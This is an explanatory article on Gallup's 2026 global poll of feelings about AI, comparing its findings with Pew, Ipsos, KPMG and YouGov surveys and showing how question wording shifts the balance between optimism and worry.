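# Gallup's 2026 poll of feelings about AI in 37 countries

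## What Gallup asked, whom and when

In September 2026 the American polling company Gallup, working with Microsoft, reported that in 34 of 37 countries more adults express positive than negative feelings about artificial intelligence (AI). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) wrote for Gallup that optimism outweighs concern, though use and trust vary widely and people in Western countries express a good deal of worry. In *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, a report for the news site Semafor, Chalfant (2026) contrasted the figures with the talk of AI doom in Washington. Other large surveys from the same period find worry at least as common as hope, so Gallup's result depends a good deal on how it counted.

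### The World Poll and the fieldwork

Gallup put its AI questions into the World Poll, a survey it has run every year since 2005. According to Gallup's *Comprehensive Global Research That Drives Strategic Leadership*, the World Poll covers more than 140 countries, home to over 95% of the world's adults, in more than 145 languages. Interviewers ask more than 100 questions, on subjects from food and housing to government and religion. Outside organisations can partner with Gallup to add their own questions. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, has done so for years with the World Risk Poll, a survey of risk and safety. According to the foundation's *About the Poll*, the latest edition is based on 143,459 interviews in 140 countries. Gallup's partner for the AI questions is Microsoft, which sells AI products.

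Gallup began the project because nobody had standardised figures on what people around the world know and think about AI, according to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. Gallup plans to collect these figures in all of the roughly 140 countries in the 2026 World Poll and to repeat the questions later to track changes over time.

Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each country, or some 37,000 in all, between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), an article on a French technology site. The results released in September did not include India, Australia, Malaysia or some of the larger European countries, among them Germany and France. RedUSERS's *La IA despierta más optimismo que pesimismo* (2026) points out that Gallup's researchers warn they will be adding countries, so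 the results are preliminary. Gallup appears not to have released results for any more countries by early December 2026.

For the World Poll, Gallup generally interviews people by telephone in countries where phones reach at least 80% of the population or where telephone polling is customary, and in their homes everywhere else. Telephone interviews are typical in the United States, Canada and Western Europe. In Africa, the Middle East, nearly all of Asia and much of Latin America, interviewers visit people at home. Telephone interviews take about half an hour and home interviews about an hour.

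For telephone samples, Gallup dials random numbers or draws from a nationally representative list. For home visits, it selects clusters of households, usually giving larger places a higher chance of selection, and sends interviewers along a random route to choose households within each cluster. Interviewers then choose the person in the household whose birthday was most recent, or pick someone at random using a table called a Kish grid. If nobody answers, they try up to three times before moving on to a substitute. "Adult" means anyone aged 15 or over. Gallup leaves out people in institutions, places too dangerous for its staff and a few thinly populated islands. It then weights the answers so that groups who were harder to reach count for more and the sample matches the country's known demographics.

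A sample of 1,000 gives a fairly good picture of a single country. For a simple random sample the margin of error on a figure near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about three percentage points either way. Clustering and weighting usually widen it somewhat. In large countries such as China the World Poll normally takes at least 2,000 people. Gallup also cautions that question wording can introduce error of its own, which no sample size removes.

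### How Gallup tested the questions

In November and December 2025, before the fieldwork, Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including both AI users and non-users. It used cognitive interviews, in which an interviewer goes through a draft question with someone to find out how they understood it, what they thought of, and how they arrived at an answer. Lau and Nugroho describe several changes that resulted from these interviews.

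The interviewers first asked people what AI meant, without prompting them. People generally talked about chatbots. They often left out search tools, smart home devices and the predictive systems that businesses use, and some South African participants used "ChatGPT" to mean any AI tool.

Gallup had also drafted an abstract definition of AI as something that lets computers and other devices "do things that usually require human thinking", but it confused people more than it helped them. In the final questionnaire, Gallup replaced it with a list of common uses (writing text, creating images, audio and video, answering questions) and the names of specific tools. The tools named vary by country, depending on which are familiar there.

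This made the question easier and its subject narrower. Someone who has just heard that list will be thinking of chatbots and image generators, and probably not of face recognition or credit scoring. The poll therefore mostly measures feelings about generative AI, which produces text, pictures and sound. Because the list of tools varies, respondents in Kenya and China may also hear different products named before they answer. Gallup knew of this risk and planned to check, as the interviews came in, whether the definition drew comparable answers across countries.

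Gallup also made a smaller change to the question about how often people use AI. The top answer in the draft was "daily", and test interviews showed that this grouped people who use AI once a day with people who use it many times a day. The two groups differed strongly in their habits and in how they felt about AI, so Gallup gave each its own answer. The daily users in the September results seem to combine them again. Gallup told the technology news site 404 Media that a daily user is either an employed person who uses AI every day for work or for personal reasons, or a person without a job who uses it every day (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

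The change to the question about feelings matters most for the headline finding. Gallup's draft asked whether AI makes people feel "more hopeful or more worried" when they think about the future. People gave fuller and more thoughtful answers to this than to other general questions about AI, but many would not choose. An Indian woman called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he counted as his company's fifteenth employee, but he was uneasy about jobs in his country and frightened of a machine that knows how people think and where they are weak. A participant in the United Kingdom had little fear for themselves and more for people at the start of their careers. An Indian participant thought that AI might improve in the future but could be dangerous now, and even ruin lives.

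Gallup dropped the choice and gave each emotion its own yes/no question in the final questionnaire, so a person as divided as the South African businessman can say yes to both a pleasant feeling and an unpleasant one. Both answers count toward the results, so the two totals can be high at the same time.

Separate questions let respondents report mixed feelings. But the British participant would answer "yes" to worry whether the worry was about their own future or other people's. Gallup captures part of that difference with two other questions, one about AI's effect on the respondent's own daily life and one about its effect on the country.

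Gallup's 48 test interviews could reveal misunderstandings but not how common each one was. Gallup held none of them in East Asia or in the Middle East, where two of the three exceptions lie. Some of the test participants were from India, which was not among the first 37 countries.

### The five measures

Interviewers ask everyone in the sample whether they have heard of AI, and skip the questions on use and attitudes for those who have not. Gallup included this awareness question to track how knowledge of AI spreads and to avoid collecting opinions from people who did not know what the questions were about. In Colombia, one of the test countries, 43% do not know of AI, according to RedUSERS.

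The filter lets through people who have heard of AI but never used it, and Gallup was unsure at first whether their opinions would be meaningful. In test interviews, these people knew less about AI than users did, but many had reasons for their opinions. One Indian who did not use AI explained that the tools improve with more training data. Lau and Nugroho called this encouraging but put off firm conclusions until Gallup had seen how well such people understood the questions in the full poll.

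In all, Gallup measures five things.

| Measure | What Gallup wants to know | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether the person has heard of AI | Everyone |
| Frequency of use | Whether and how often the person uses AI, for work or for personal reasons | Aware adults |
| Emotional response | Which of several emotions the person feels about AI, yes or no for each | Aware adults |
| Expected impact | Whether AI will do more good or harm to the country, and to the person's own daily life | Aware adults |
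| Trust | How far the person trusts AI to provide accurate information | Aware adults |

Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, told Gault that the poll's trust question covers only accuracy, though trust in AI could also mean believing that it is safe, fair, transparent or careful with private information. A person who expects great things of AI can still report low trust if they think its answers are often wrong.

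Lau and Nugroho give happy, sad and worried as examples of the emotions Gallup asked about. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, adds curiosity, which it says was the most common answer. Worry was the most common unpleasant emotion. Begeek also describes curiosity as the most common positive feeling. How Gallup classifies curiosity makes a real difference to the totals, because so many people report it and because it isn't clearly favourable, since people can be curious about something they dread.

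For each country, Gallup totals the aware adults who said yes to at least one positive emotion and, separately, those who said yes to at least one negative emotion. Someone who is both curious and worried is included in both totals. A country is one of the 34 if its positive total is larger. The totals don't reflect how strong the feelings are, so slight curiosity counts as much as dread.

### The country median, and what the 43% means

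Gallup summarizes results across the 37 countries with the country median, which is the percentage for the nineteenth country when all 37 are ranked from lowest to highest. Every country counts equally, whatever its population, so Malta has the same weight as China. The median is therefore not a percentage of the countries' combined population, although some news reports call it an average.

Across the countries polled, a median of 81% of all adults have heard of AI tools, and a median of 43% have used one for work or personal reasons. Among adults who have heard of AI tools, a median of 72% report at least one positive feeling about AI and 41% report at least one negative feeling.

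Journalists have interpreted the 43% in two ways. Gault wrote that a median of 43% used AI tools daily. Antipov, who keeps close to Gallup's text, wrote that 43% had used them at least once. The Spanish news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), reported that 57% had never used the technology, which is consistent with 43% having used it at least once.

The 43% is the share who have ever used AI, and 404 Media was mistaken in treating it as daily use. If the median for daily use were 43%, at least nineteen countries would have 43% or more of their adults using AI every day. Singapore has the highest share in the poll, at 46%, but the next figures RedUSERS lists are 37% for Israel, 35% for China and 31% for Malta. Antipov puts typical daily use at 29% in seven rich Western countries and 17% in the other thirty.

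Gallup describes awareness, any use and frequent use as an "adoption ladder", and countries differ widely on these measures. In Singapore, 96% of adults have heard of AI, 79% have used it and 46% use it daily. In Malawi, the figures are 12%, 3% and 1%.

These differences affect whose feelings Gallup reports for each country. Subtracting users from aware adults leaves about 17% of Singapore's adults who know of AI but have not used it, a small part of those asked the emotion questions. In Malawi it leaves about 9% of adults, but they are three-quarters of everyone who has heard of AI. The Malawian answers also come from few people. If Gallup interviewed 1,000 Malawians, only about 120 would have heard of AI, and the margin of error for a group that size is roughly nine percentage points, three times the margin for the full sample.

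News reports sometimes omit that a percentage covers only adults who know of AI. Begeek, for example, reports that 74% of Americans feel worried about AI, while Antipov gives the same 74% as a share of American adults who know of it. The difference is small in a country where nearly everyone has heard of AI, but in Malawi a percentage of aware adults leaves out 88% of the adult population.

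## The case that most of the world is favourable to AI

The favourable reading starts from the findings that many people report pleasant feelings about AI and that unpleasant feelings seldom outnumber pleasant ones. Diego-Rosell put optimism in the title of Gallup's report, and told Gault that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". If that is right, the alarm in American politics is regional, and people in most other places are looking forward to the technology.

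The same contrast appears in the title of GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* (2026). The video, part of the outlet's coverage of the UN General Assembly, features Jon Clifton, Gallup's chief executive, and Teresa Hutson of Microsoft. GZERO Media introduces the poll as evidence of "a striking divide" in how people feel. Diego-Rosell is more guarded. Begeek quotes him calling attitudes to AI "multidimensional", because a person can be curious about AI, use it often, see promise in it and still doubt its answers.

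### Positive feelings

Positive feelings about AI are more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries polled, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. A one-point lead, well within sampling error, would count the same in that total as a fifty-point lead. But the country medians are 72% for positive feelings and 41% for negative ones, so few of the 34 leads are likely to be narrow.

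The share of adults aware of AI who report at least one positive feeling about it is highest in China (90%), Singapore (89%) and Kenya (87%). Singapore is a rich city-state, China has a large AI industry, and Kenya is much poorer than either. Countries seem to need neither wealth nor a large AI industry of their own for people to feel favourable towards AI.

Curiosity makes up much of these totals, since Begeek puts it far ahead of the other emotions. Supporters of the favourable reading see this as encouraging, because people who dread a technology might be expected to avoid it rather than want to know more. ABC Color stresses in its headline that some of the goodwill comes from people who have never used AI. Their opinion is based on what they have heard and hope for, and experience could still change it in either direction.

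### Expected benefits

According to Chalfant, most adults who are aware of AI expect it to improve their daily lives in 25 countries, and most expect it to help their country in 18.

China leads here too. RedUSERS reports that 93% of people there think AI will do more good than harm to the country, and that the same share expects it to improve their daily lives. Some articles give 90% for China, which counts people who feel at least one positive emotion, and others give 93%, which counts people who expect good effects. Estrategia & Negocios' *Estudio* (2026), an EFE report in a Central American business magazine, does not distinguish between the two measures and says only that 93% of Chinese respondents answered positively.

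In Singapore, 83% expect AI to improve their daily lives. RedUSERS reports that 69% of Singaporeans expect it to help the country, while Begeek gives 77%. In Nigeria, 68% expect AI to help the country, and Begeek describes a similar expectation among Israelis. The American figure is 36%, and RedUSERS lists only Malawi, Egypt and Bangladesh below it.

Malawi and Bangladesh complicate the favourable reading. Neither is among Gallup's three exceptions, so in both countries more adults who are aware of AI report positive feelings about it than negative ones. Yet at most about a third of these adults expect AI to do their country good.

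They are extreme cases of a wider gap between feeling positive about AI and expecting it to help the country. At least 16 of the 34 countries with a positive balance of feeling have no majority that expects national benefit. Part of the gap arises because a country counts among the 34 if positive feelings outnumber negative ones, but counts among the 18 only if more than half of aware adults expect national benefit. A country where 48% feel positive and 40% negative, and where 45% expect AI to help the country, 30% expect harm and the rest expect neither or do not know, would be in the 34 but not the 18, even though its optimists outnumber its pessimists by three to two. Many of the 19 countries without a majority for national benefit may be like this, so the lack of a majority does not show that they are pessimistic.

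The rest of the gap reflects the difference between how people feel about AI and what they expect it to do. Someone can be curious about AI, or enjoy using it, without thinking it will make the nation better off. People can also judge what a chatbot does for them more easily than what AI will do to an economy, including other people's jobs. In at least seven countries, a majority expects to gain personally from AI, but no majority expects the country to gain. The participant in Gallup's test interviews who feared little for themselves but more for people starting their careers reasoned similarly.

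Only 18 of the 37 countries have a majority expecting AI to benefit their country, so the median country's share is at most 50%. For personal benefit, 25 countries have a majority, so the median is above 50%. Gault's summary, that most people surveyed felt good about AI and expected it to improve their country, therefore holds for feelings in the typical country but overstates how many people there expect a national benefit.

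Trust in AI is also much lower than expectations of it. In China, 93% of people expect AI to help them, but only 58% trust it to be accurate. Across the 37 countries, the median share who trust AI's answers a great deal is 36%, according to Begeek. An optimist can reply that such low trust makes people's good opinion of AI more credible, because they hold it while aware of the faults of current systems.

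### The Google and Ipsos survey

A survey that Google commissioned from another polling company points in the same general direction, by a smaller margin. Between 22 September and 10 October 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults online, roughly 1,000 in each of 21 countries. One question asked whether, when they think about AI, people are more excited about the possibilities or more concerned about the risks. It offered four answers:

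- excited (16% chose this);
- mostly excited but somewhat concerned (37%);
- mostly concerned but somewhat excited (28%);
- concerned (18%).

The first two answers add up to 53% more excited, and the last two to 46% more concerned. The question is comparative and has no middle answer, so people with mixed feelings had to lean one way. This makes it a stricter test of favourable opinion than Gallup's separate yes/no questions, and more people still leaned towards excitement. However, nearly two-thirds of respondents chose one of the two mixed answers, and about as many were fully excited as fully concerned.

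The figures for each country, ranked by excitement, are as follows. Because Ipsos rounds each answer, some rows add up to 99% or 101%.

| Country | More excited | More concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 80% | 20% |
| United Arab Emirates | 71% | 29% |
| India | 69% | 31% |
| Mexico | 69% | 32% |
| South Korea | 65% | 34% |
| South Africa | 65% | 36% |
| Brazil | 61% | 38% |
| Argentina | 58% | 42% |
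| Poland | 56% | 44% |
| Singapore | 56% | 43% |
| Italy | 50% | 50% |
| Belgium | 47% | 53% |
| Germany | 47% | 53% |
| Australia | 47% | 53% |
| Spain | 46% | 54% |
| United Kingdom | 45% | 55% |
| Ireland | 44% | 56% |
| Japan | 44% | 55% |
| France | 43% | 57% |
| Canada | 34% | 65% |
| United States | 33% | 66% |

Counted by country, as Gallup counts, the survey is evenly divided, with excitement leading in ten countries, concern leading in ten, and Italy split. The overall 53% comes from the strength of feeling in places like Nigeria and the Emirates. The geography fits Gallup's account well. Japan is the only one of the ten countries in Asia, Africa, the Gulf and Latin America (including Mexico) that leans towards concern, and Poland is the only one of the eleven in Europe, North America and Australia that leans towards excitement.

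In its own summary of the survey, Google wrote that emerging markets "feel the most optimistic about AI" and singled out India and Mexico. It acknowledged that many people have concerns, and gave the low American figure as an example.

The table also hints at how countries still missing from Gallup's results might score. Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland all lean towards concern in the Ipsos survey, but all three are among Gallup's 34. France and Germany are no more concerned than Ireland or Canada by Ipsos's measure, give or take a point. Gallup may well find a positive balance there too when it adds them, and India looks very likely to be favourable. Gallup's count could therefore stay lopsided even if it added several countries where a comparative question finds concern ahead.

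Ipsos also asked whether AI is currently having a positive or negative effect on various parts of life, and the answers were much more favourable. On how people get information, 66% saw a positive effect and 16% a negative one. The figures were 62% and 16% for work, and 65% and 17% for learning. The gap was smallest for keeping information and systems secure, at 51% and 23%. Even in the ten countries that lean towards concern, more people saw a positive effect on work than a negative one. In the United Kingdom the figures were 59% and 20%, and in Japan 46% and 11%. This is probably the survey's best evidence for the favourable reading, because it shows that many people who are more concerned than excited about AI still think it is doing some good now.

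Interest in AI is broader still, with 77% of respondents saying they were very or somewhat interested in learning about it. This is consistent with how prominent curiosity was in Gallup's results. But only 53% were more excited than concerned, so at least 24% were interested without leaning towards excitement.

The trend supports the optimistic case less than it used to. In an earlier round of the survey, Ipsos found that excitement rose from 50% in 2023 to 55% in 2024 across 16 countries, while the share who had used generative AI in the past year rose from 38% to 47%. In 2025, Ipsos surveyed all of these countries again except the Netherlands. A simple average of the 15 is about 53% for excitement and 62% for use. The comparison is inexact without the Netherlands, but use evidently grew quickly in 2025 while excitement did not grow.

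Ipsos's sampling methods may somewhat overstate support for AI. Outside the United States, it used online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people while they are browsing the web. People without internet access could not take part, and those who answer surveys online are likely to be more comfortable with technology than the general population. Among the respondents, 83% in India and 84% in Nigeria had used generative AI within the past year. Gallup's telephone calls and home visits reach people whom such a survey misses, and Gallup still finds favourable majorities in Nigeria and Kenya, at least among those who have heard of AI.

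### The Melbourne and KPMG study

Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, ran a still larger survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported that 83% expected AI to bring a range of benefits, and about four in five were also concerned about its risks.

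If 83% expected benefits and 80% were concerned, at least 63% were in both groups. Most respondents therefore expected benefits despite their concern, and nearly everyone who expected benefits might also have been worried. Counting only the worried or only the optimists would misrepresent what these people thought. As in Gallup's and Ipsos's results, people in emerging economies were more trusting and more optimistic than people in advanced ones.

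Microsoft, Google and KPMG all sell AI products or advice about AI, and all have reason to welcome a finding that the public likes it. A sponsor's influence would show most easily in the choice of questions and in which results lead the summary. It seems less likely to explain the regional pattern, which recurs across surveys with different questions, samples and sponsors. Judging by all three surveys, favourable opinion of AI is strongest in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The size of its lead depends heavily on whether people can report both hope and worry or must choose one.

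## The case that the world is worried about AI

On 17 September 2026, days before Gallup released its results, the Pew Research Center published a survey with contrasting results. Pew is a non-partisan American research organisation funded mainly by a charity, not by a company that sells AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) reports that more people think AI will destroy jobs than think it will create them. It also reports that awareness of AI is growing, and that concern is growing in some places.

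The case that the world is worried about AI rests on surveys like this one. Gallup asked people which emotions they feel about AI, while Pew asked whether they were more concerned or excited about it and how they expected it to affect jobs. In almost every country, pessimists outnumbered optimists on both of Pew's questions.

### Concern and excitement in Pew's 2026 survey

Pew's report and Gallup's poll each cover 37 countries, but the two sets differ. Both include the United States, Israel and Nigeria. Australia is in Pew's set but not in Gallup's first results.

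The AI questions appear to belong to Pew's Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey. Interviews for that survey ran from 8 February to 13 May 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026). Interviewers reached people by telephone, face to face and online. Gallup was one of the three firms that directed the work, according to Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*. The quality of the interviewing is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast between the two polls. The American figures seem to come from a separate survey that Pew ran from 22 to 28 June.

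In the American questionnaire, which Pew Research Center (2026) published in August, people say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel:

- more excited than concerned;
- more concerned than excited;
- equally concerned and excited.

Across the 37 countries, a median of 37% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to the technology news site TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

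That is nearly the reverse of Gallup's count, in which negative feelings led in only three countries. It is also the simplest argument that the world is worried about AI. When people are asked which feeling is stronger and can decline to choose, those who do choose mostly pick concern.

In the same Pew figures, well under half of adults in the median country are mainly concerned about AI, and a larger share are equally concerned and excited. An optimist could cite that larger group as fairly as a pessimist could. Pew's results show that firm enthusiasm for AI is rare, but they don't show that most people are mainly worried about it.

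### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Pew had asked about concern and excitement a year earlier in 25 countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) drew on interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and with 5,023 Americans that June. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 of the 24 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and most of the European ones. They interviewed people in person in ten others, including India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Israel. Australians answered through a panel that Pew's partners had recruited by random sampling.

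Across the countries surveyed in 2025, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50% each, followed by Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%). Brazil's high figure suggests that worry about AI is not purely Western. No more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited, and they outnumbered the mainly concerned only in Israel and South Korea.

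The table lists six countries in both this survey and Gallup's first results. The last column shows which of Gallup's two groups of emotions was more common in each country in 2026.

| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | More common in Gallup's poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | Negative feelings |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | Positive feelings |
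| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | Positive feelings |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | Positive feelings |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | Positive feelings |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | Positive feelings |

The contrast is starkest in Canada, which Gallup counts among its 34 favourable countries. Pew found that five times as many Canadians were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited. In Kenya, 87% of adults aware of AI told Gallup they had at least one positive feeling about it, while 17% of adults told Pew they were mainly excited.

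Only 48% of Kenyans in Pew's survey had heard or read anything about AI, but 91% chose one of the three answers, so more than four in ten Kenyan adults gave an opinion on something they had apparently never heard of. In India, 46% had heard of AI and 74% answered. Gallup's filter excludes such people. Their answers may reflect a general attitude to new technology more than a view of AI, and they make Pew's results for the poorest countries less reliable than those for Japan or France.

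Between the two surveys, the median for "more concerned" rose from 34% to 37%. The comparison is loose because Pew added countries, which can move the median even if nobody changes their mind. Individual countries are a better guide. In the United States, the share who were mainly concerned went from 50% to 52%, which could be chance. South Korea changed more clearly. In 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, the lowest share of the 25 countries, and 22% were mainly excited. By 2026, the excited no longer outnumbered the concerned. Pew reports growing concern only "in some places", and the results are too weak to conclude that worry surged worldwide in a single year.

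### Nervousness in the Ipsos AI Monitor

A defender of the favourable reading could object that Pew's question makes people choose between feelings that they hold at the same time. That objection is harder to make against the AI Monitor, a yearly Ipsos survey. It asks people whether they agree with a series of statements about products and services that use AI, including one about being excited and one about being nervous. The same person can agree with both, as in Gallup's poll. The fifth edition, published in June 2026, covers 32 countries and is separate from the survey that Ipsos carried out for Google.

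Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports as its central finding that nervousness and excitement about AI are nearly equal, and adds that the same people increasingly feel both. Gallup's medians for positive and negative feelings are 31 points apart, while Ipsos found almost no gap, though its format also allows mixed feelings. A forced choice therefore cannot fully explain why other polls look more negative than Gallup's. Ipsos used a different list of countries, and it compared nervousness with excitement alone, whereas Gallup's positive total also includes milder feelings such as curiosity.

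The near-tie in the Ipsos poll comes partly from averaging regions that lean in opposite directions. People in Asia and Latin America are more likely to feel excited and to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous. Ipsos and Gallup thus find the same regional pattern but disagree about the overall balance. Ipsos's 32-country average would shift toward excitement if it replaced a few European countries with Asian ones.

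The trend is also mixed. The share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who feel nervous about them rose to 52%. These figures come from *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). They appear to be Ipsos's own, so they are not a second source of evidence. Since both shares rose, the extra nervousness did not come from people deciding that AI is useless. At least 11% must have been in both groups in 2025, because the two shares add up to 111%.

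India had the sharpest rise in nervousness in that series, 14 points in a year, while excitement rose by two. Indians still leaned heavily towards excitement in the survey for Google, so people can evidently become more nervous quickly and still be excited.

The subtitle of the 2026 Ipsos Monitor refers to a deepening divide between wonder and worry, but Ipsos describes attitudes in its summary as having changed little since the jump between the 2022 and 2023 editions, when ChatGPT appeared. The Monitor's evidence that the world is worried is the level of nervousness, which is about as high as the level of excitement after several years of growing familiarity with AI. It offers little evidence that opinion is now turning quickly against AI.

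### Caution in YouGov's 17 markets

In December 2024 YouGov, a British polling company, asked adults in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role in everyday life over the next decade. The most common reported answer was "cautious", at 22%, followed by "concerned" at 17%, "optimistic" at 16% and "excited" at 7%. YouGov concluded that opinion leaned more towards caution than optimism.

If each person gave one answer, the first two answers add up to 39% and the last two, the hopeful ones, to 23%. But the 39% includes the cautious group, and caution, like curiosity in Gallup's poll, does not clearly belong to either side. Someone can be cautious about a tool they like and use every day. Without the cautious group, the hopeful answers lead by 23% to 17%.

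Indonesia had the highest share of cautious people, 34%, but at least a quarter of Indonesians were optimistic. The share who were concerned was highest in France (27%), the United States (26%) and Great Britain (25%), which fits the regional pattern in the other surveys. YouGov interviewed everyone online, and in India and Mexico it sampled only city dwellers. The survey is also nearly two years old, so it is weaker evidence of worldwide worry than Pew's or Ipsos's work.

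### Jobs and inequality

General feelings are hard to interpret, and the worried reading gains a good deal when pollsters turn to particular consequences. Pew asked people what AI would do to jobs in their country over the next 20 years. In the American version, Pew alternated the order of "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" so that neither answer gained from coming first. The country medians, as TechSpot gives them, were:

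- fewer jobs, 46%;
- not sure, 25%;
- not much difference, 13%;
- more jobs, 9%.

The median share of people expecting fewer jobs is five times the median share expecting more. "Fewer jobs" led in 34 of 37 countries, coincidentally the same count that Gallup reached for positive feelings. The exceptions were Nigeria, where 27% expected more jobs and 26% fewer, and Thailand and the Philippines, where the largest group was unsure. Pew therefore seems to have counted the countries where "fewer jobs" was the most common of all four answers. If it had compared only "fewer" with "more", Thailand and the Philippines might well have been counted too.

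TechSpot's headline, that most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market, is a slight overstatement. The median was 46%, so in at least half of the countries no majority held this view. Pew's own title, which compares those who expect losses with those who expect growth, is more exact.

Expectations of job losses were highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76% each, and in the United States, at 71%. The figures were generally much lower in poorer countries, partly because more people there were unsure. In many middle-income countries, people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to expect fewer jobs, largely because poorer and less educated people more often said they did not know. People who had heard a lot about AI were also more likely to expect losses. If those who are now unsure come to agree with their better-informed compatriots, the share expecting job losses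 will grow as knowledge of AI spreads. This is a guess, and Pew cannot yet test it with a trend across countries, because it had previously asked the question only in the United States.

Being young and well informed seems to make people more positive about AI in general but more pessimistic about its effect on jobs. In 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that young adults were generally more enthusiastic about AI than older adults. Among Israelis, 46% of those under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. The same Pew Research Center survey found more enthusiasm among people who had heard more about AI. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about it, 39% were mainly excited, about twice the share among those who had heard a little. Yet in 2026, adults under 35 were the group most concerned about job losses in a number of countries.

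Pew found that more people expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. As with jobs, this view is more common in rich countries. It contradicts a promise that some technology executives have made for AI. It is also a separate worry from job losses, since a country could keep its jobs while most of the gains go to people who are already well off.

Other pollsters have found similar fears. YouGov polled nine Western countries and found that majorities in most of them expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Respondents were most positive about AI in healthcare and in everyday tasks at work and at leisure, and typically most negative about its effect on jobs, the news media and older people. In a poll by the research firm Public First, described by GZERO Media, the most common fears included job losses, misuse by bad actors and humans losing control of advanced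 AI. Many respondents spoke of AI "taking control", a fear that a question about employment would not measure.

Pew's jobs question has a weakness as a measure of worry, because it records what people expect and not whether they mind. Someone close to retirement, or living in a country short of workers, might expect fewer jobs without worrying about it. Most people probably do regard fewer jobs as bad news, but the 46% who expect them shouldn't all be counted as worried.

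### Liking AI and expecting it to cost jobs

People who argue that the world is worried about AI have the strongest case when they accept that many people like it. They then don't need to dispute Gallup's figures on feelings, only the inference that people who feel good about AI also expect it to turn out well for their society.

Ipsos's findings on work show how people can both like AI and worry about it. In the 2026 Monitor, 62% of workers reported that AI had saved them time at work in the past year, including 68% of Generation Z and 46% of baby boomers. Workers who save time have a good reason to like AI, but they can also see that the same work now takes fewer hours, and they may wonder whether their employer will cut jobs. Such doubts may be one reason why Gallup found majorities expecting a personal benefit from AI in more countries than it found majorities expecting a national one.

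Even in Nigeria, the country most hopeful about jobs in Pew's survey, more people expect AI to help their country than expect it to create jobs. Gallup found that 68% of Nigerian adults who are aware of AI expect it to help the country. If about 61% of Nigerians have heard of AI, as Pew found in 2025, that is about 41% of all adults. Only 27% of adults told Pew that AI would bring more jobs, so many Nigerians seem to expect it to help the country in some other way.

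South Korea is the clearest case. In Ipsos's autumn 2025 survey for Google, 65% of South Koreans were more excited than concerned about AI. In Pew's survey a few months later, 76% expected it to leave the country with fewer jobs. The surveys used different samples, and the first was online, so the figures can't be combined exactly. If both are taken at face value, at least 41% of South Koreans were more excited than concerned about AI and also expected it to reduce employment.

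## How question wording changes the answer

Gallup and Pew can get opposite results from the same people, even if everyone answers honestly and both samples are sound. To see how, imagine 100 adults:

- 30 have only positive feelings about AI;
- 20 have only negative feelings;
- 40 have both;
- 10 have neither.

### Three formats and the same hundred people

The World Poll asks separate yes/no questions, so the 40 people with mixed feelings say yes to both positive and negative feelings. The positive total is 30 + 40 = 70, and the negative total is 20 + 40 = 60.

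On a comparative question with a middle answer, like Pew's, those 40 people can choose "equally concerned and excited" and be counted in neither total. If they all do, 30 people are more excited and 20 are more concerned. One journalist could then report that 70% of adults feel good about AI, and another that fewer than a third are mainly excited about it.

If the pollster removes the middle answer, the 40 people who chose it have to choose between excitement and worry. Suppose 28 choose worry and 12 choose excitement. The number of excited people rises from 30 to 42, and the number of worried people rises from 20 to 48, so worry becomes the more common answer.

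Positive feelings lead by ten points in both of the first two results. People with mixed feelings add equally to both totals on the yes/no questions, so the lead is the difference between the 30 and the 20. A middle answer lowers both totals, but it can't reverse the lead if everyone with mixed feelings chooses it.

In practice many of them won't choose the middle answer, because people who feel both things can feel one more strongly. The woman in Gallup's test interviews who called herself 70% hopeful might well have passed it over. Suppose that 22 of the 40 choose "more concerned", 4 choose "more excited" and 14 stay in the middle. Concern then leads by 42 to 34, even though people could choose a middle answer.

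| Format | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate yes/no questions | 70 | none | 60 |
| Comparative, and all 40 take the middle answer | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Comparative, and 26 of the 40 pick a side anyway | 34 | 14 | 42 |
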